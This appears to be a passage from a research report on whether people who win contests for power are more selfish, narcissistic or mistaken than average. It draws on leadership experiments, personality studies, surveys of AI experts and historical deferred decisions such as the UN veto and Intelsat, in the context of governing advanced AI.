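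Gulzar's *Politicians* (2015) describes a study of 240 villages and more than 10,000 potential first-time politicians. In every village, staff met 50 randomly chosen citizens one at a time and held training sessions open to everyone. They described a politician's job either as a way to gain respect and influence or as a way to help others and provide services to the community.

*Motivating Political Candidacy and Performance*, an earlier version of the study, found that simply approaching randomly chosen citizens made them five times as likely to stand for office. When the staff publicly stressed helping others rather than status, more people stood and voters elected more of them. A year later, village policy was closer to what citizens wanted. Publicly stressing personal benefits led fewer people to stand.

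Gulzar and Khan measured what elected councils did over a year, which makes this the most realistic of the experiments. It is less clear why policy improved. The appeal to service may have attracted more generous people, which would be a selection effect. But neighbours who heard the same appeal may also have expected more of whoever won, and even a selfish councillor might have behaved better to keep their approval. That would be an incentive effect, and it would disappear if councillors no longer needed that approval.

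Councils also got better at serving the citizens of their own villages. A council can follow its voters' wishes closely and still ignore everyone else, as can leaders who need a large coalition.

### Giving power to people at random

Randomly appointed leaders can still abuse their position. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues randomly assigned 478 business students in Switzerland to be leaders or followers. Each of the 162 leaders made one anonymous decision about how much money everyone in their group would receive.

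Each leader had either one follower or three. By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. The leader could give up 10 points to give each follower 20 more, or gain 50 points by taking a total of 60 from the followers. Some leaders also had a fourth option, which was to gain 150 points by taking a total of 180 from the followers. Both selfish options reduced the group's total points, and leaders with three followers split the loss equally among them.

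Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, later ran the same game with students at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. The two studies found these shares of leaders choosing a selfish option:

| Leader's position | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% |
| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% |
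| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% |

Having more options made leaders more selfish in both studies, but having more followers did so only in the original, so the replication succeeded in part. Even the result for options is fragile, because it was no longer statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues put back the leaders they had excluded because the sessions were too small to guarantee anonymity. They suggest that leaders who can identify their followers may be less willing to take from them.

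The way the game defines power also complicates its results. A leader with one follower takes all 60 points from that person, while a leader with three takes only 20 from each. Some leaders may have found the smaller loss to each follower easier to justify, without feeling any more powerful. The fourth option is simply a bigger temptation, and it may have made the milder selfish choice look moderate. In the replication, 29% of leaders with four options chose the milder one, slightly more than the 25% who chose it when it was the most selfish option available.

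Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment followed 168 leaders through 15 rounds. Before it began, the researchers asked participants what a responsible leader should do. Only 3% endorsed the selfish option, and everyone learned the results. Each leader began with one follower. After five rounds, 72 randomly chosen leaders received two more followers, and after ten rounds they could also choose the most selfish option.

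People who scored as honest on a personality questionnaire behaved better at the start, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of gaining power. Selfish choices were most common among leaders who had both more power and high testosterone. Mead (2018) proposed that narcissism explains this pattern, because power increases people's sense of entitlement most when they have high testosterone. The paper also noted that not everyone misuses power.

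Random appointment rules out a selection effect, but the result could still be an incentive effect or an office effect. A leader who takes 150 points when the option appears may have wanted to all along. Another part of Giurge and colleagues' experiment gives better evidence of a change in judgement. After learning their role but before dividing the money, leaders considered three moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give an overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain. The researchers scored how much weight each leader gave to principles such as justice and the common good.

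Leaders with three followers scored about 7 points lower than those with one, against an average of 39. The leaders had nothing to gain from their answers, so temptation can't easily explain the difference. It isn't clear that this reasoning affected what they did with the money, though, because the two were linked in only some of the statistical models.

### Choosing deciders by lot

If people who want power use it worse than people picked at random, one remedy is to choose decision-makers by lot, as many countries choose juries. In the earlier example of a three-stage contest, ruthless people made up 5% of contenders but had a 30% chance of winning. A lottery among the same contenders would reduce that chance to 5%. Choosing a large group by lot would be safer still, since 101 people drawn from that population would have practically no chance of including a ruthless majority.

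A lottery can't correct faults that most people share. If most of the population gives no weight to the interests of digital minds, an assembly drawn from it will probably give them none either. The people picked can also decline to serve. If every ruthless person accepts and only half of the others do, the share of ruthless members rises from 5% to nearly 10%.

The larger drawback is that a lottery prevents good selection as well as bad. In Weidmann and colleagues' simulation, choosing managers for economic decision-making skill did significantly better than choosing them at random. In Denmark, the students who wanted to enter public administration cheated 36% of the time, compared with an average of 42% for the whole sample. Filling those jobs by lottery would have made the civil service less honest. Someone who can't seek another term also has less reason to listen to voters.

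A compromise would be to test candidates for ability and then draw lots among those who pass. Judging by Hanna and Wang's results, this would probably produce able deciders of average honesty, but it would also give a good deal of influence to whoever wrote the test. The Pakistani experiment suggests a less drastic approach, which is to invite randomly chosen citizens to stand and let voters decide. This brings in people who would not have put themselves forward, and voters can still reject candidates they distrust.

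None of these schemes prevents a person from changing after getting power or from giving in to temptation. The Swiss leaders were chosen by lot, and 78% of those with the most power took money from their followers. So a lottery meant to pick better deciders also needs limits on what they can do. Rivals in a race to advanced AI would also need to agree to the lottery before they knew who would win, as with a promise to share the winnings.

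### What small stakes and short tasks leave out

The stakes in these experiments were small. A manager in Essex could earn at most an extra £12 for leading a team well, and leaders in the first Swiss game took home between $12 and $21. Barfort and colleagues found in pilot studies that the size of the payoffs didn't affect how much students cheated. This is somewhat reassuring, but the studies couldn't offer anything as valuable as control of a country. Someone who would never betray a classmate for $5 might do terrible things to gain that control, or to keep a hated rival from gaining it.

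The tasks were also too short for holding office to change people much. The first Swiss experiment took about 15 minutes, too little time to attract flatterers or lose touch with critics, as Wiblin said successful people do. Real leaders might get worse than the students did as these pressures build up, or they might grow into their responsibilities and learn from mistakes.

Most leaders have to care about their reputations, so an anonymous game may make them look more selfish than they would be in office. But a ruler whom nobody can remove has little to fear from a bad reputation, so the anonymous student may be more like that ruler than an ordinary politician is.

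Selection in the laboratory was also mild. The keen managers were the top third of each session, and they only had to circle a high number. Suppose a trait has a correlation of 0.1 with success in a contest, and both follow a bell curve. The most successful third will average 0.11 standard deviations above the population on that trait, while the most successful one in a million will average about 0.5. A tendency that is barely visible in a laboratory could therefore be substantial among heads of state, if the same relationship holds at the extremes. Personality studies of leaders can test this more directly, because their subjects have already won such contests.

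Every leader in these games also worked within rules that somebody else had written. A Swiss student could take 150 extra points but could not rewrite the list of options, recruit more followers or keep the position after the session ended.

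## Measured traits and opinions of people who hold power

Presidents and chief executives have won much harder contests than the leaders in those experiments, but they rarely agree to take a personality test, so researchers usually ask other people to rate them. A search by Smith, Hachen and colleagues (2025) found 40 studies of "dark" personality traits, such as narcissism, in real politicians. Outside raters supplied at least some of the data in 80% of the studies, and politicians took part directly in only 17.5%.

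Most of this research concerns the dark triad: Machiavellianism, narcissism (grandiosity and a need for admiration) and psychopathy (callousness, impulsivity and a lack of remorse). The dark tetrad adds sadism. Everyone has these traits to some degree, and a high score isn't a diagnosis.

### Strongmen as experts see them

Nai and Toros (2020), in *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, used ratings by more than 1,800 scholars of 157 candidates in 81 elections between June 2016 and July 2019. About six experts rated each candidate from 0 to 4 on short statements, for example that the candidate tends to be callous or insensitive. Nai and Toros separately selected 14 successful politicians whom observers often describe as autocratic, including Vladimir Putin, Viktor Orbán, Narendra Modi and Donald Trump.

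| Average rating (0 to 4) | 14 autocrats | 143 other candidates | 59 of those others who are on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 2.99 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.45 |

These differences are large. The 0.9-point gap in psychopathy is about 1.2 standard deviations. Nai and Toros give a smaller figure, 0.67, but they used a shortcut meant for two groups of equal size.

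However, the experts already knew how these politicians behaved. A scholar who has watched a president threaten journalists will probably rate that president as callous, so the ratings may partly measure autocratic behaviour rather than personality. The experts also leaned slightly to the left, and the psychopathy gap shrinks by nearly half when these politicians are compared with other right-wing candidates. A single rating also cannot distinguish someone who was callous before winning power from someone who became callous in office, and Putin had already led Russia for most of two decades when he was rated.

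The study compares politicians only with each other, so it can't show that politics selects for dark traits. Its autocratic group also leaves out people such as Marine Le Pen and Geert Wilders, who had not won national power, so it can't show whether the traits helped the 14 people in the group win. Nai and Toros cite mixed evidence on this from other research. Candidates whom experts rate high in psychopathy tend to attract more votes, and less agreeable politicians tend to be more successful. But Danish politicians score higher than Danish voters on honesty–humility, a trait that is low in people who exploit others. This is consistent with the finding that the Copenhagen students who wanted public jobs cheated less than their classmates.

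The comparison among politicians is still relevant to deferral. Someone who consolidates power over everyone else would probably come from the group that tries to concentrate power, and experts think worse of that group than of other politicians. The groups do overlap, since Emmanuel Macron, whom nobody classed as an autocrat, also scored above 3.5 on narcissism.

Metz (2025), in *(Don't) fear the bad leader*, argues that research on bad leadership gives too much weight to leaders' traits and that followers and institutions also help produce bad leadership. Even people without dark personalities tolerate a leader who breaks the rules if they see the leader as one of their own and think the group benefits. A callous politician might therefore do little damage in one country and a great deal in another. This seems right about elected leaders, but it is less reassuring about a ruler who needs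 hardly any followers.

### Psychopathy and narcissism in ordinary leaders

Researchers have far more data on managers, students and soldiers than on heads of government. Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé analysed 92 studies of psychopathy and leadership, according to Iowa State University (2018). In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms report that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective when they did, and that their employees disliked them intensely. Men with these tendencies were more likely to become leaders, while women with them received worse ratings as leaders.

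Credé sees no evidence for the popular idea that executive suites are full of psychopaths. The link between psychopathy and leadership also depends on how researchers measure leadership. In *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad, Big Five, and Leadership Intention*, psychopathy was associated with the number of leadership positions a person had held, but not with whether peers regarded them as an informal leader.

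*Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes between emerging as a leader and being good at it. Across 18 samples with 3,131 people, narcissism had a correlation of 0.12 with emerging as a leader, or 0.16 after a correction for imprecise measurement. Most of these studies were of undergraduates in exercises such as group discussions with no appointed leader. The corrected correlation was 0.18 when the raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known them longer, although the two estimates overlap. On average, narcissists didn't lead noticeably better or worse than other people, but they thought they led better. Narcissism had a correlation of 0.29 with effectiveness when leaders rated themselves and 0.04 when their supervisors rated them.

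Narcissists tend to be outgoing, and this accounts for their whole advantage in emerging as leaders. The corrected correlation between narcissism and extraversion is 0.55, and extraversion correlates at 0.33 with emerging as a leader. If groups choose outgoing people and ignore narcissism, the expected correlation between narcissism and emerging as a leader is 0.55 × 0.33, or about 0.18, close to the 0.16 that Grijalva and colleagues found. Once they held extraversion constant, narcissists were no more likely than anyone else to emerge as leaders.

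The people who gain power would still be more narcissistic than average, because extraversion and narcissism go together. But the extra narcissism would mostly be the sociable, self-assured kind. Questionnaires count believing that one is good at influencing people as narcissistic, along with showing off and exploiting others. That belief is much less worrying than the other two traits in someone who will make decisions for everyone. Psychopathy scales can also mix more and less worrying traits, by combining a lack of empathy with boldness.

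Narcissism in general is linked to destructive leadership, though. *Narcissism and Destructive Leadership* (2025) combines 24 samples and finds a correlation of 0.44 between the two, much stronger than the link between narcissism and becoming a leader.

Hafeez and Qadeer (2026), in *When and Which Dark Traits Shine*, argue that the word "dark" prejudges these traits and leads scholars to design studies that confirm what they already believe. They reviewed 107 studies that connect the dark triad with benefits such as resilience, self-confidence and mental toughness. But they included only studies that examined a positive outcome, so their review can't show how the benefits compare with the harm. Many of the benefits they list also go to the person with the trait. Resilience and self-confidence, for example, would make a ruler who doesn't care about other people harder to remove.

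### Following students for fourteen years

Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) studied whether disagreeable people, meaning those who tend to be selfish, aggressive and manipulative, gain more power at work. They measured people's personalities before their careers began to avoid mistaking the effects of power for its causes.

In the first study, 457 people filled in a personality questionnaire as undergraduate or business students at one of three American universities. About 14 years later, they reported how much influence they had at work, how much control they had over subordinates, and where they stood in the hierarchy. The second study did the same with 214 other former students and also asked two to four of each person's colleagues, who largely agreed with that person's own answers.

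Being disagreeable as a student had almost no effect on later power. The standardised effect was 0.045 in the first study and 0.020 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero, compared with about 0.25 for extraversion in both. Moderately disagreeable people did no better than very nice or very nasty ones, and disagreeable people had no advantage even in workplaces with a combative culture. An older analysis of 73 samples, *Personality and leadership* (2002), found a correlation of 0.08 between leadership and agreeableness, which is slight evidence against the popular belief that disagreeable people are more likely to gain power.

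Colleagues' descriptions in the second study suggest why. Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which was associated with having more power, but they were also less generous and helpful, which was associated with having less. The first path was about +0.11 and the second about −0.16, so they roughly cancelled out. This balance depends on people needing their colleagues' goodwill. Someone who could replace most colleagues with AI systems would lose less by being unkind, though they would also have fewer people to intimidate.

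The result is only mildly reassuring, because nice people did not rise faster either, so these workplaces did not keep selfish and deceitful people out of power. Anderson and colleagues suggest that when a chief executive behaves badly, the position may be the cause. In this report's terms, that would be an office effect or an incentive effect, not a selection effect.

The participants were also far from the highest positions of power. They were about 38 years old on average and had risen through ordinary organisations. Nobody knows whether a trait that has no effect on who becomes a department head also has none on who becomes a head of state. Anderson cautioned that the findings don't apply directly to electoral politics, although he expects disagreeable politicians to have trouble keeping allies (Medical Xpress, 2020). The studies looked at how people gain power, not how they keep it.

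### Senators and Swedish politicians

Two studies of politicians give a more favourable picture than the expert ratings. In *Virtues, Vices, and Political Influence in the U.S. Senate* (2016), Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues coded the nonverbal behaviour of 151 American senators in their speeches for signs of virtues such as courage and wisdom and of vices such as psychopathy. When they took on leadership roles, senators who showed signs of virtue became more influential, while those who showed signs of vice, especially psychopathy, gained no influence or lost some.

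This is evidence that a legislature can reward decency, because senators need each other's votes. But the study covers only people who had already won a seat, so it can't show who gets elected. Gestures and facial expressions are also an uncertain guide to character, especially in people whose job involves performing.

Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues had much better data in *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), because Sweden keeps detailed records on its whole population. They examined all of the country's municipal politicians and members of parliament. For men, they used the cognitive tests and leadership assessments that the armed forces gave to conscripts, usually long before any political career. In theory, politicians might score poorly, because able people can earn more elsewhere and anyone can enjoy good government without helping to govern.

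Swedish politicians were significantly more intelligent than the people they represented, and the armed forces rated them as better leaders. They also compared well with their siblings, so a privileged upbringing doesn't explain the difference. Their parents' incomes and occupations were spread evenly across society. Dal Bó and colleagues call this an inclusive meritocracy.

The Swedish study shows more clearly than any other that a real contest for power can select for part of wisdom, but it is the same part that the Essex experiment measured in managers. Conscripts took no test of generosity or willingness to change their minds, and an intelligent, capable politician can lack both. Sweden is a rich democracy with little corruption, where parties choose the candidates on their lists and voters can remove them. A contest to control advanced AI might have none of these features.

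### How a weak correlation grows at the top

Most of the correlations with gaining power are below 0.2, which psychologists would usually call small. Narcissism, with a correlation of 0.16, accounts for less than 3% of the variation in who emerges as a leader. The effect can be larger for a winner who has beaten many rivals.

Suppose n people compete and the one with the highest score wins. The score could reflect anything that helps in the contest. If the score and some trait both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and r is the correlation between them, then each person's trait is

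trait = r × score + √(1 − r²) × noise.

The noise has nothing to do with the score, so it averages zero even among winners. The winner's expected trait is therefore

r × m,

where m is the expected highest value in n random draws from a bell curve. It is 1.54 for 10 contenders, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The table applies this to the published figures, treating Anderson and colleagues' effects as if they were correlations. The last three columns show how far the average winner stands above an average contender, in standard deviations.

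| Trait | Source | r | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | Grijalva and colleagues | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Disagreeableness | Anderson and colleagues, first study | 0.045 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Disagreeableness, highest plausible value | Anderson and colleagues, first study | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Agreeableness | *Personality and leadership* | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
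| Extraversion | Anderson and colleagues, first study | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

On these figures, the average winner among 1,000 contenders would be more narcissistic than about 70% of them. About three winners in ten would still be less narcissistic than the average contender.

The change is greater at the extremes. The most narcissistic 1% of contenders make up about 3.4% of the winners of contests with 1,000 entrants. If winners of such contests led five companies or governments, there would be about a 16% chance that at least one of the five leaders was in that 1%, compared with 5% for five people picked at random. That matters if any one leader could cause a disaster or seize control alone.

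Narcissism and destructive leadership have a correlation of 0.44, so a winner who is 0.52 standard deviations more narcissistic would also be about 0.23 standard deviations more destructive as a leader (0.44 × 0.52). This assumes that narcissism is equally harmful whichever of its components helped the person win, and the evidence on extraversion gives some reason to doubt that.

Concern about other people is the part of wisdom most at issue in many deferred choices, but it is unclear whether winners have more or less of it than average. Anderson and colleagues' best estimate is that winners are very slightly less kind than average, while *Personality and leadership* finds them slightly kinder.

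The formula can also be used to check more dramatic claims. Hafeez and Qadeer cite a finding that 5.9% of people in a corporate sample were psychopaths, compared with 1.2% in the community. If psychopathy followed a bell curve and everyone in the corporate sample had beaten nine rivals to get there, this difference would require a correlation of more than 0.5 between psychopathy and success. That is very hard to reconcile with Landay and colleagues' finding that psychopaths are only slightly more likely to lead. The difference is more likely due to a small or unusual sample.

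Luck is one of several things that could make the formula wrong. The corrected figure of 0.16 removes some of the randomness in how people judge leaders, but real contests also involve plenty of chance events, such as a rival's illness or a recession in an election year. If luck accounts for half of the variation in outcomes, the correlation falls from 0.16 to 0.11 and the shift for the best of 1,000 falls from 0.52 to 0.37.

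The number of contenders is also hard to determine. Tens of millions of Americans are eligible to be president, but only a few have a serious chance in any election. With two contenders, m is 0.56 and the shift in narcissism is 0.09. Those two have already won earlier contests, which may have rewarded the same trait or a different one. Someone who founded a company at 25 and still controls it may never have competed against colleagues for the job, although the company has had to outlast its rivals.

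The largest uncertainty is about the extremes, because researchers measured these correlations mostly among students and ordinary employees. The formula would overstate the danger if extreme narcissists alienate so many people that they drop out before the final stages. But ruthlessness might help someone win a struggle for control of a country much more than it helps them become a manager, in which case the danger is greater than the formula implies. The 14 strongmen could be an example of this second possibility, but experts' opinions of 14 famous men aren't enough to establish it.

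### What technology leaders and AI experts believe

Two equally kind people can make very different choices about space or digital minds if their beliefs differ, so it also matters whether the people likely to gain power share the beliefs of the wider public.

David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed American technology entrepreneurs for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019) and compared them with campaign donors and the public. The entrepreneurs favoured redistribution, liberal social policies, and openness to trade and immigration, but were conservative on government regulation. Few other wealthy Americans hold this combination. Broockman and colleagues attribute it partly to values that people in the industry share, which suggests that self-interest doesn't fully explain it.

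A decision-maker with these views might be more willing to share money than control, and therefore much more likely to accept a windfall clause than an agreement to let outsiders make the deferred choices. But the survey covered technology businesses in general, several years before the current AI boom, and some prominent founders have changed their politics since.

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports Pew Research Center surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. The experts worked in universities as well as companies, so their answers are only a rough guide to the views of AI companies' staff, and an even rougher guide to those of the companies' leaders. Of the experts, 56% thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. When asked about the growing use of AI in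 daily life, 47% of the experts and 11% of the public said they felt more excited than concerned.

The two groups were much closer on who should control AI. More than half of each wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and more than half of each worried that the government would regulate AI too little. So despite their optimism, experts as a group don't seem to want AI developers to be free to do as they like.

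That optimism has at least three possible explanations, each with a different implication for deferral. Experts may know more, which would be a reason to trust them. Optimists may be more likely to choose a career in AI (a selection effect). Or people may come to believe in AI because their salary depends on it (an effect of their position). The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

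A contest can favour optimists even when everyone is equally honest and well informed. Suppose ten developers are each deciding whether to take a risky step. The true chance of catastrophe is 20%, and each would go ahead only if they thought it was below 15%. Their estimates are independent and right on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Any one developer has about a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 82%. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 12%, which is 1.54 standard deviations below the true chance, the same figure as in the table for the best of 10.

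Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. If the first developer to act also gains the power to make later choices, that person may be no more selfish than the other nine, but will probably have been the most mistaken about the danger. Pooling the estimates would help a great deal, because the average of all ten has a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points and would almost never fall below 15%. But the developers would have to share their honest estimates, and the most optimistic one would have to accept being outvoted.

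## Historical cases of choices left to later rulers

Unlike correlations among managers and politicians, historical cases can show what happened to a particular choice between its deferral and its settlement, at least when people deferred it openly. Four well-documented cases come from Russia in 1917, the United States in 1787, the United Nations in 1945 and the satellite organisation Intelsat in 1964. They illustrate mechanisms but can't be used to estimate a success rate, because they aren't a random sample of postponed choices. Historians probably also write more about deferrals that end in disaster or deadlock than about those that end quietly.

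| Deferred choice | Expected decider | Actual decider | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia: land and the form of the state | An elected Constituent Assembly | The Bolsheviks, after an armed takeover | One-party rule and, later, collective farms |
| United States: the import of slaves and, in effect, slavery itself | Congress, from 1808 | Congress, with extra seats for slaveholding states | A ban on imports, but slavery until the Civil War |
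| United Nations: the great powers' veto | A conference of all members after about ten years | The five powers with the veto | No conference and no change to the veto |
| Intelsat: permanent control of the satellite network | A conference of member governments | The same conference | Less American control |

### Russia's Constituent Assembly

After Tsar Nicholas II abdicated in March 1917, a Provisional Government of mostly liberal politicians took charge of Russia. It left two of the largest questions, who should own the land and what form the state should take, to a Constituent Assembly that adult men and women would elect. Nobody had elected the ministers, so they doubted their right to give away other people's estates. They also feared that peasant soldiers would leave the war against Germany to claim a share of the land.

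The ministers pictured the Constituent Assembly as something close to the imagined deliberator, a body with a clear mandate and time to think. But lawyers spent months on a model electoral law, and in August the government postponed the vote from September to November. Meanwhile, peasants seized estates. The Bolsheviks, a Marxist party that promised immediate peace and land, took the capital, Petrograd, on 7 November, 18 days before voting began. Within two days they issued a decree that handed the estates to local peasant bodies. They took most of the decree from the programme of their rivals, the Socialist Revolutionaries, and acknowledged in it that only the Constituent Assembly could settle the land question in full.

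The Bolsheviks let the election go ahead and lost it, winning about a quarter of the vote to the Socialist Revolutionaries' 40% or so. When the Assembly met on 18 January 1918, it refused to endorse the Bolshevik programme, and the Bolshevik delegates walked out. Before dawn the guards told the remaining delegates to go home, and when they returned they found the building closed. By then they had approved the outline of a land law and proclaimed a democratic federal republic, but neither took effect. The peasants kept the land for roughly twelve years, until the state forced most of them into collective farms.

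The Bolsheviks had fewer votes than their main rivals, but soldiers in and around Petrograd and Moscow supported them heavily. Lenin argued in 1919 that this local strength had mattered more than the national total. The contest also selected for people who were willing to settle the choice early, because respecting the deferral was a handicap. Socialist Revolutionaries who joined the Provisional Government had to ask peasants to wait for land, while the Bolsheviks could promise them land at once.

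Any party that had seized power and then lost an election would have had reason to dissolve the Assembly. Even the Provisional Government didn't keep to its own plan. Its last leader, Alexander Kerensky, proclaimed a republic in September without waiting for the delegates. Nobody can know whether an assembly elected in June would have survived, but it would have faced a much weaker Bolshevik party, and an early decision on land would have taken away one of that party's best promises.

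### Slavery in the American Constitution

The US Constitutional Convention, which MacAskill takes as a model for viatopia, also deferred a choice about slavery. Delegates from South Carolina and Georgia warned that their states would stay out of the union if the federal government could stop the import of slaves. The compromise barred Congress from banning imports before 1808 and barred any amendment to that rule before then. James Madison objected that a twenty-year delay would allow as much harm as no limit at all, but James Wilson told Pennsylvania's ratifying convention that the clause prepared the way for ending slavery altogether.

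The delegates therefore left the choice to later members of Congress, but they also settled how much weight each state would have there. Under the three-fifths clause, a state's seats in the House of Representatives depended on its free population plus three-fifths of the people enslaved there. A state with 300,000 free and 200,000 enslaved people counted as 420,000, so each free resident had 40% more representation than one in a state without slavery. The clause also gave slave states extra weight in presidential elections, because a state's number of electors depends partly on its House seats. Thomas Jefferson, a slaveholder, won the election of 1800 by eight electoral votes, and historians have estimated that the clause gave him at least twelve.

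On the narrow question of imports, a later Congress did what opponents of the slave trade had hoped. In 1807 it passed a ban that took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. Slaveholders could support the ban without turning against slavery. Many planters in Virginia had more enslaved workers than they could use, and could sell them further south for more once imports stopped. The delay did a lot of harm, as Madison had feared. South Carolina reopened its trade at the end of 1803 and brought in tens of thousands of enslaved people before the ban took effect.

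The Constitution set no date for reconsidering slavery itself. The enslaved population grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860. From 1836 to 1844 the House automatically set aside petitions against slavery, so the people who were supposed to reconsider it refused even to hear the request. Enslaved people had the most at stake but could not vote, and a larger enslaved population gave a state more votes in the House and the Electoral College.

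Slavery in the United States ended only after slaveholding states gave up their votes in Congress. By 1860 the North's free population had grown enough to elect Abraham Lincoln without the South, and eleven states then seceded and withdrew from Congress. More than 600,000 soldiers died in the war that followed. In January 1865 the House approved the amendment abolishing slavery by 119 votes to 56, just above the two-thirds it needed. The amendment would have failed easily if members from the eleven states had been there to oppose it.

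Trying to settle the dispute over slavery in 1787 might have gone worse, because South Carolina and Georgia could have formed a separate country with no limit on slavery. The more avoidable mistake, at least in principle, was giving people who profited from slavery extra weight in the later decision. Even that would have been hard to avoid, since some southern delegates wanted to count enslaved people in full when allocating seats in Congress.

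### The United Nations conference that never met

The founders of the United Nations deferred a choice about power within the organisation. In 1945 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China took permanent seats on the Security Council, which can order sanctions and military action, and each could veto its decisions. Many smaller states objected. In CIVICUS's *Global Governance* (2026), Heba Aly, who directs a coalition that campaigns for a review of the UN Charter, describes Article 109 as a concession to them. The concession came with a promise that members would revisit the veto by the organisation's tenth year. In a tentative research note, van der Merwe and Hadshar judge that the veto was probably close to inevitable, so the objectors may not have been able to get better terms.

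The five permanent members of the UN Security Council can each veto changes to the UN Charter, but not the calling of a conference to review it. Under *Chapter XVIII* of the Charter, which covers amendments, calling a conference takes two-thirds of the General Assembly, where every country has one vote, and any nine members of the Security Council. In 1955 alone, a simple majority of the Assembly and any seven Council members were enough. Changes take effect only after two-thirds of all UN members, including all five permanent ones, have ratified them. Ryan (2026), in *Reviewing the UN Charter*, puts the present requirement at 129 countries.

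This division suited the great powers. State Department minutes from the founding conference show that the American delegation was willing to let two-thirds of members call a review instead of three-quarters, a small concession while it could still block the outcome. According to a cable from its Department of External Affairs (1945), Australia proposed that amendments should need the support of only three of the five permanent members, provided the Assembly approved them twice. The proposal failed. Time's *From Where to Where*, a report on the new Charter, warned that amendment would be no easier in 1955 unless the great powers had become weaker or changed their minds.

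When the choice came due in 1955, the Western powers could delay it without openly refusing. Britain opposed any definite decision that year, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission at the United Nations*. A British draft, included in the *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission*, called a conference desirable "at an appropriate time". The State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs* set out a similar American plan to agree to a conference in principle and leave the date open. The United States had an election the following year and no firm positions on what to change, and a conference at a bad moment might do more harm than good. The Americans also expected the Soviet Union to refuse to ratify any change to the veto. Governments could find similarly sensible reasons to delay in almost any year.

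The Assembly voted in November 1955 to hold the conference at an appropriate time, and the Security Council agreed, though the Soviet Union voted against it. *Reviving Article 109* (Sharei, 2026) reports that the Assembly asked a committee open to every member to fix a date, and renewed its mandate six times by 1965. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1967) describes a meeting that September. The Assembly then voted to keep the committee, this time with no deadline for a report, and the conference has still not met.

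The later decisions were therefore left to the holders of the same five permanent seats on the UN Security Council. The original five got their seats by winning the Second World War. The Communist government in Beijing took over China's seat in 1971, and Russia inherited the Soviet Union's in 1991. Each of the five still has a full veto, although Sharei calculates that their share of the world's population has fallen from more than half in 1945 to 26%, probably in part because the British and French empires broke up.

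The Security Council's five permanent members have occasionally accepted change. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from 11 members to 15. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, yet all five ratified the amendment within 20 months. The US Senate approved it by 71 votes to 0. Newly independent countries had helped to more than double the UN's membership by then, and Sharei argues that holding out almost alone would have harmed Moscow. But the enlargement left the veto untouched, so the new members couldn't overrule the five. This fits the models in which politicians block any change that might remove them from office.

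Other members have found ways to work around the veto. Hathaway, Mills and Zimmerman (2024), in *How to Reform the UN Without Amending Its Charter*, note that members have amended the Charter only three times but have often reinterpreted it. Since 1950 the Assembly has been able to call an emergency session when the Council fails to act, and since 2022 it has had to debate every veto within ten working days. These debates can embarrass a government but can't compel it. Ryan similarly argues for finally holding the conference because it would put public pressure on the five even if they later refused to ratify anything.

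### Why Intelsat's deferral worked

Intelsat began in 1964 as a group of governments that wanted to own and run a global network of communications satellites together. ITSO, the intergovernmental body that continues part of its work, puts the number of founding countries at 11. Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, explains how they agreed so quickly. The United States wanted an early success in the space race and hoped to forestall a private network by the telephone company AT&T, which would probably have served only developed countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. They accepted American control for the time being in return for a US promise to renegotiate.

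Under the interim agreements, the United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. An American company, COMSAT, managed the satellites. The 14 most important kinds of decision needed 12.5% of the votes beyond the American share, which meant some European support. For some of these, including budgets and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans alone could delay these decisions but not block them.

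Intelsat's founders left the permanent division of control to a later conference and specified the process for settling it. Article IX of the interim agreement, cited in a 1967 paper in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers*, required the governing committee to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The United States then had to convene the talks, and every party to the new agreements would have a say in policy. The committee reported in December 1968, and delegates met two months later. Japan and Australia offered a compromise in 1970, the delegates agreed on a text in May 1971, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American share of the vote at 40% and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979.

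The Americans could probably have stalled, because the interim agreements stayed in force until the new ones replaced them. But they had already made the early decisions they cared about most, above all the choice of geostationary satellites. These stay above one point on Earth and work with simpler ground stations, so they were better suited to poorer countries. The network covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The Americans also needed the cooperation of other governments, which had to allow ground stations on their territory and had votes on which radio frequencies the satellites could use. A system that foreigners resented would have defeated the aim of winning them over from the Soviet Union.

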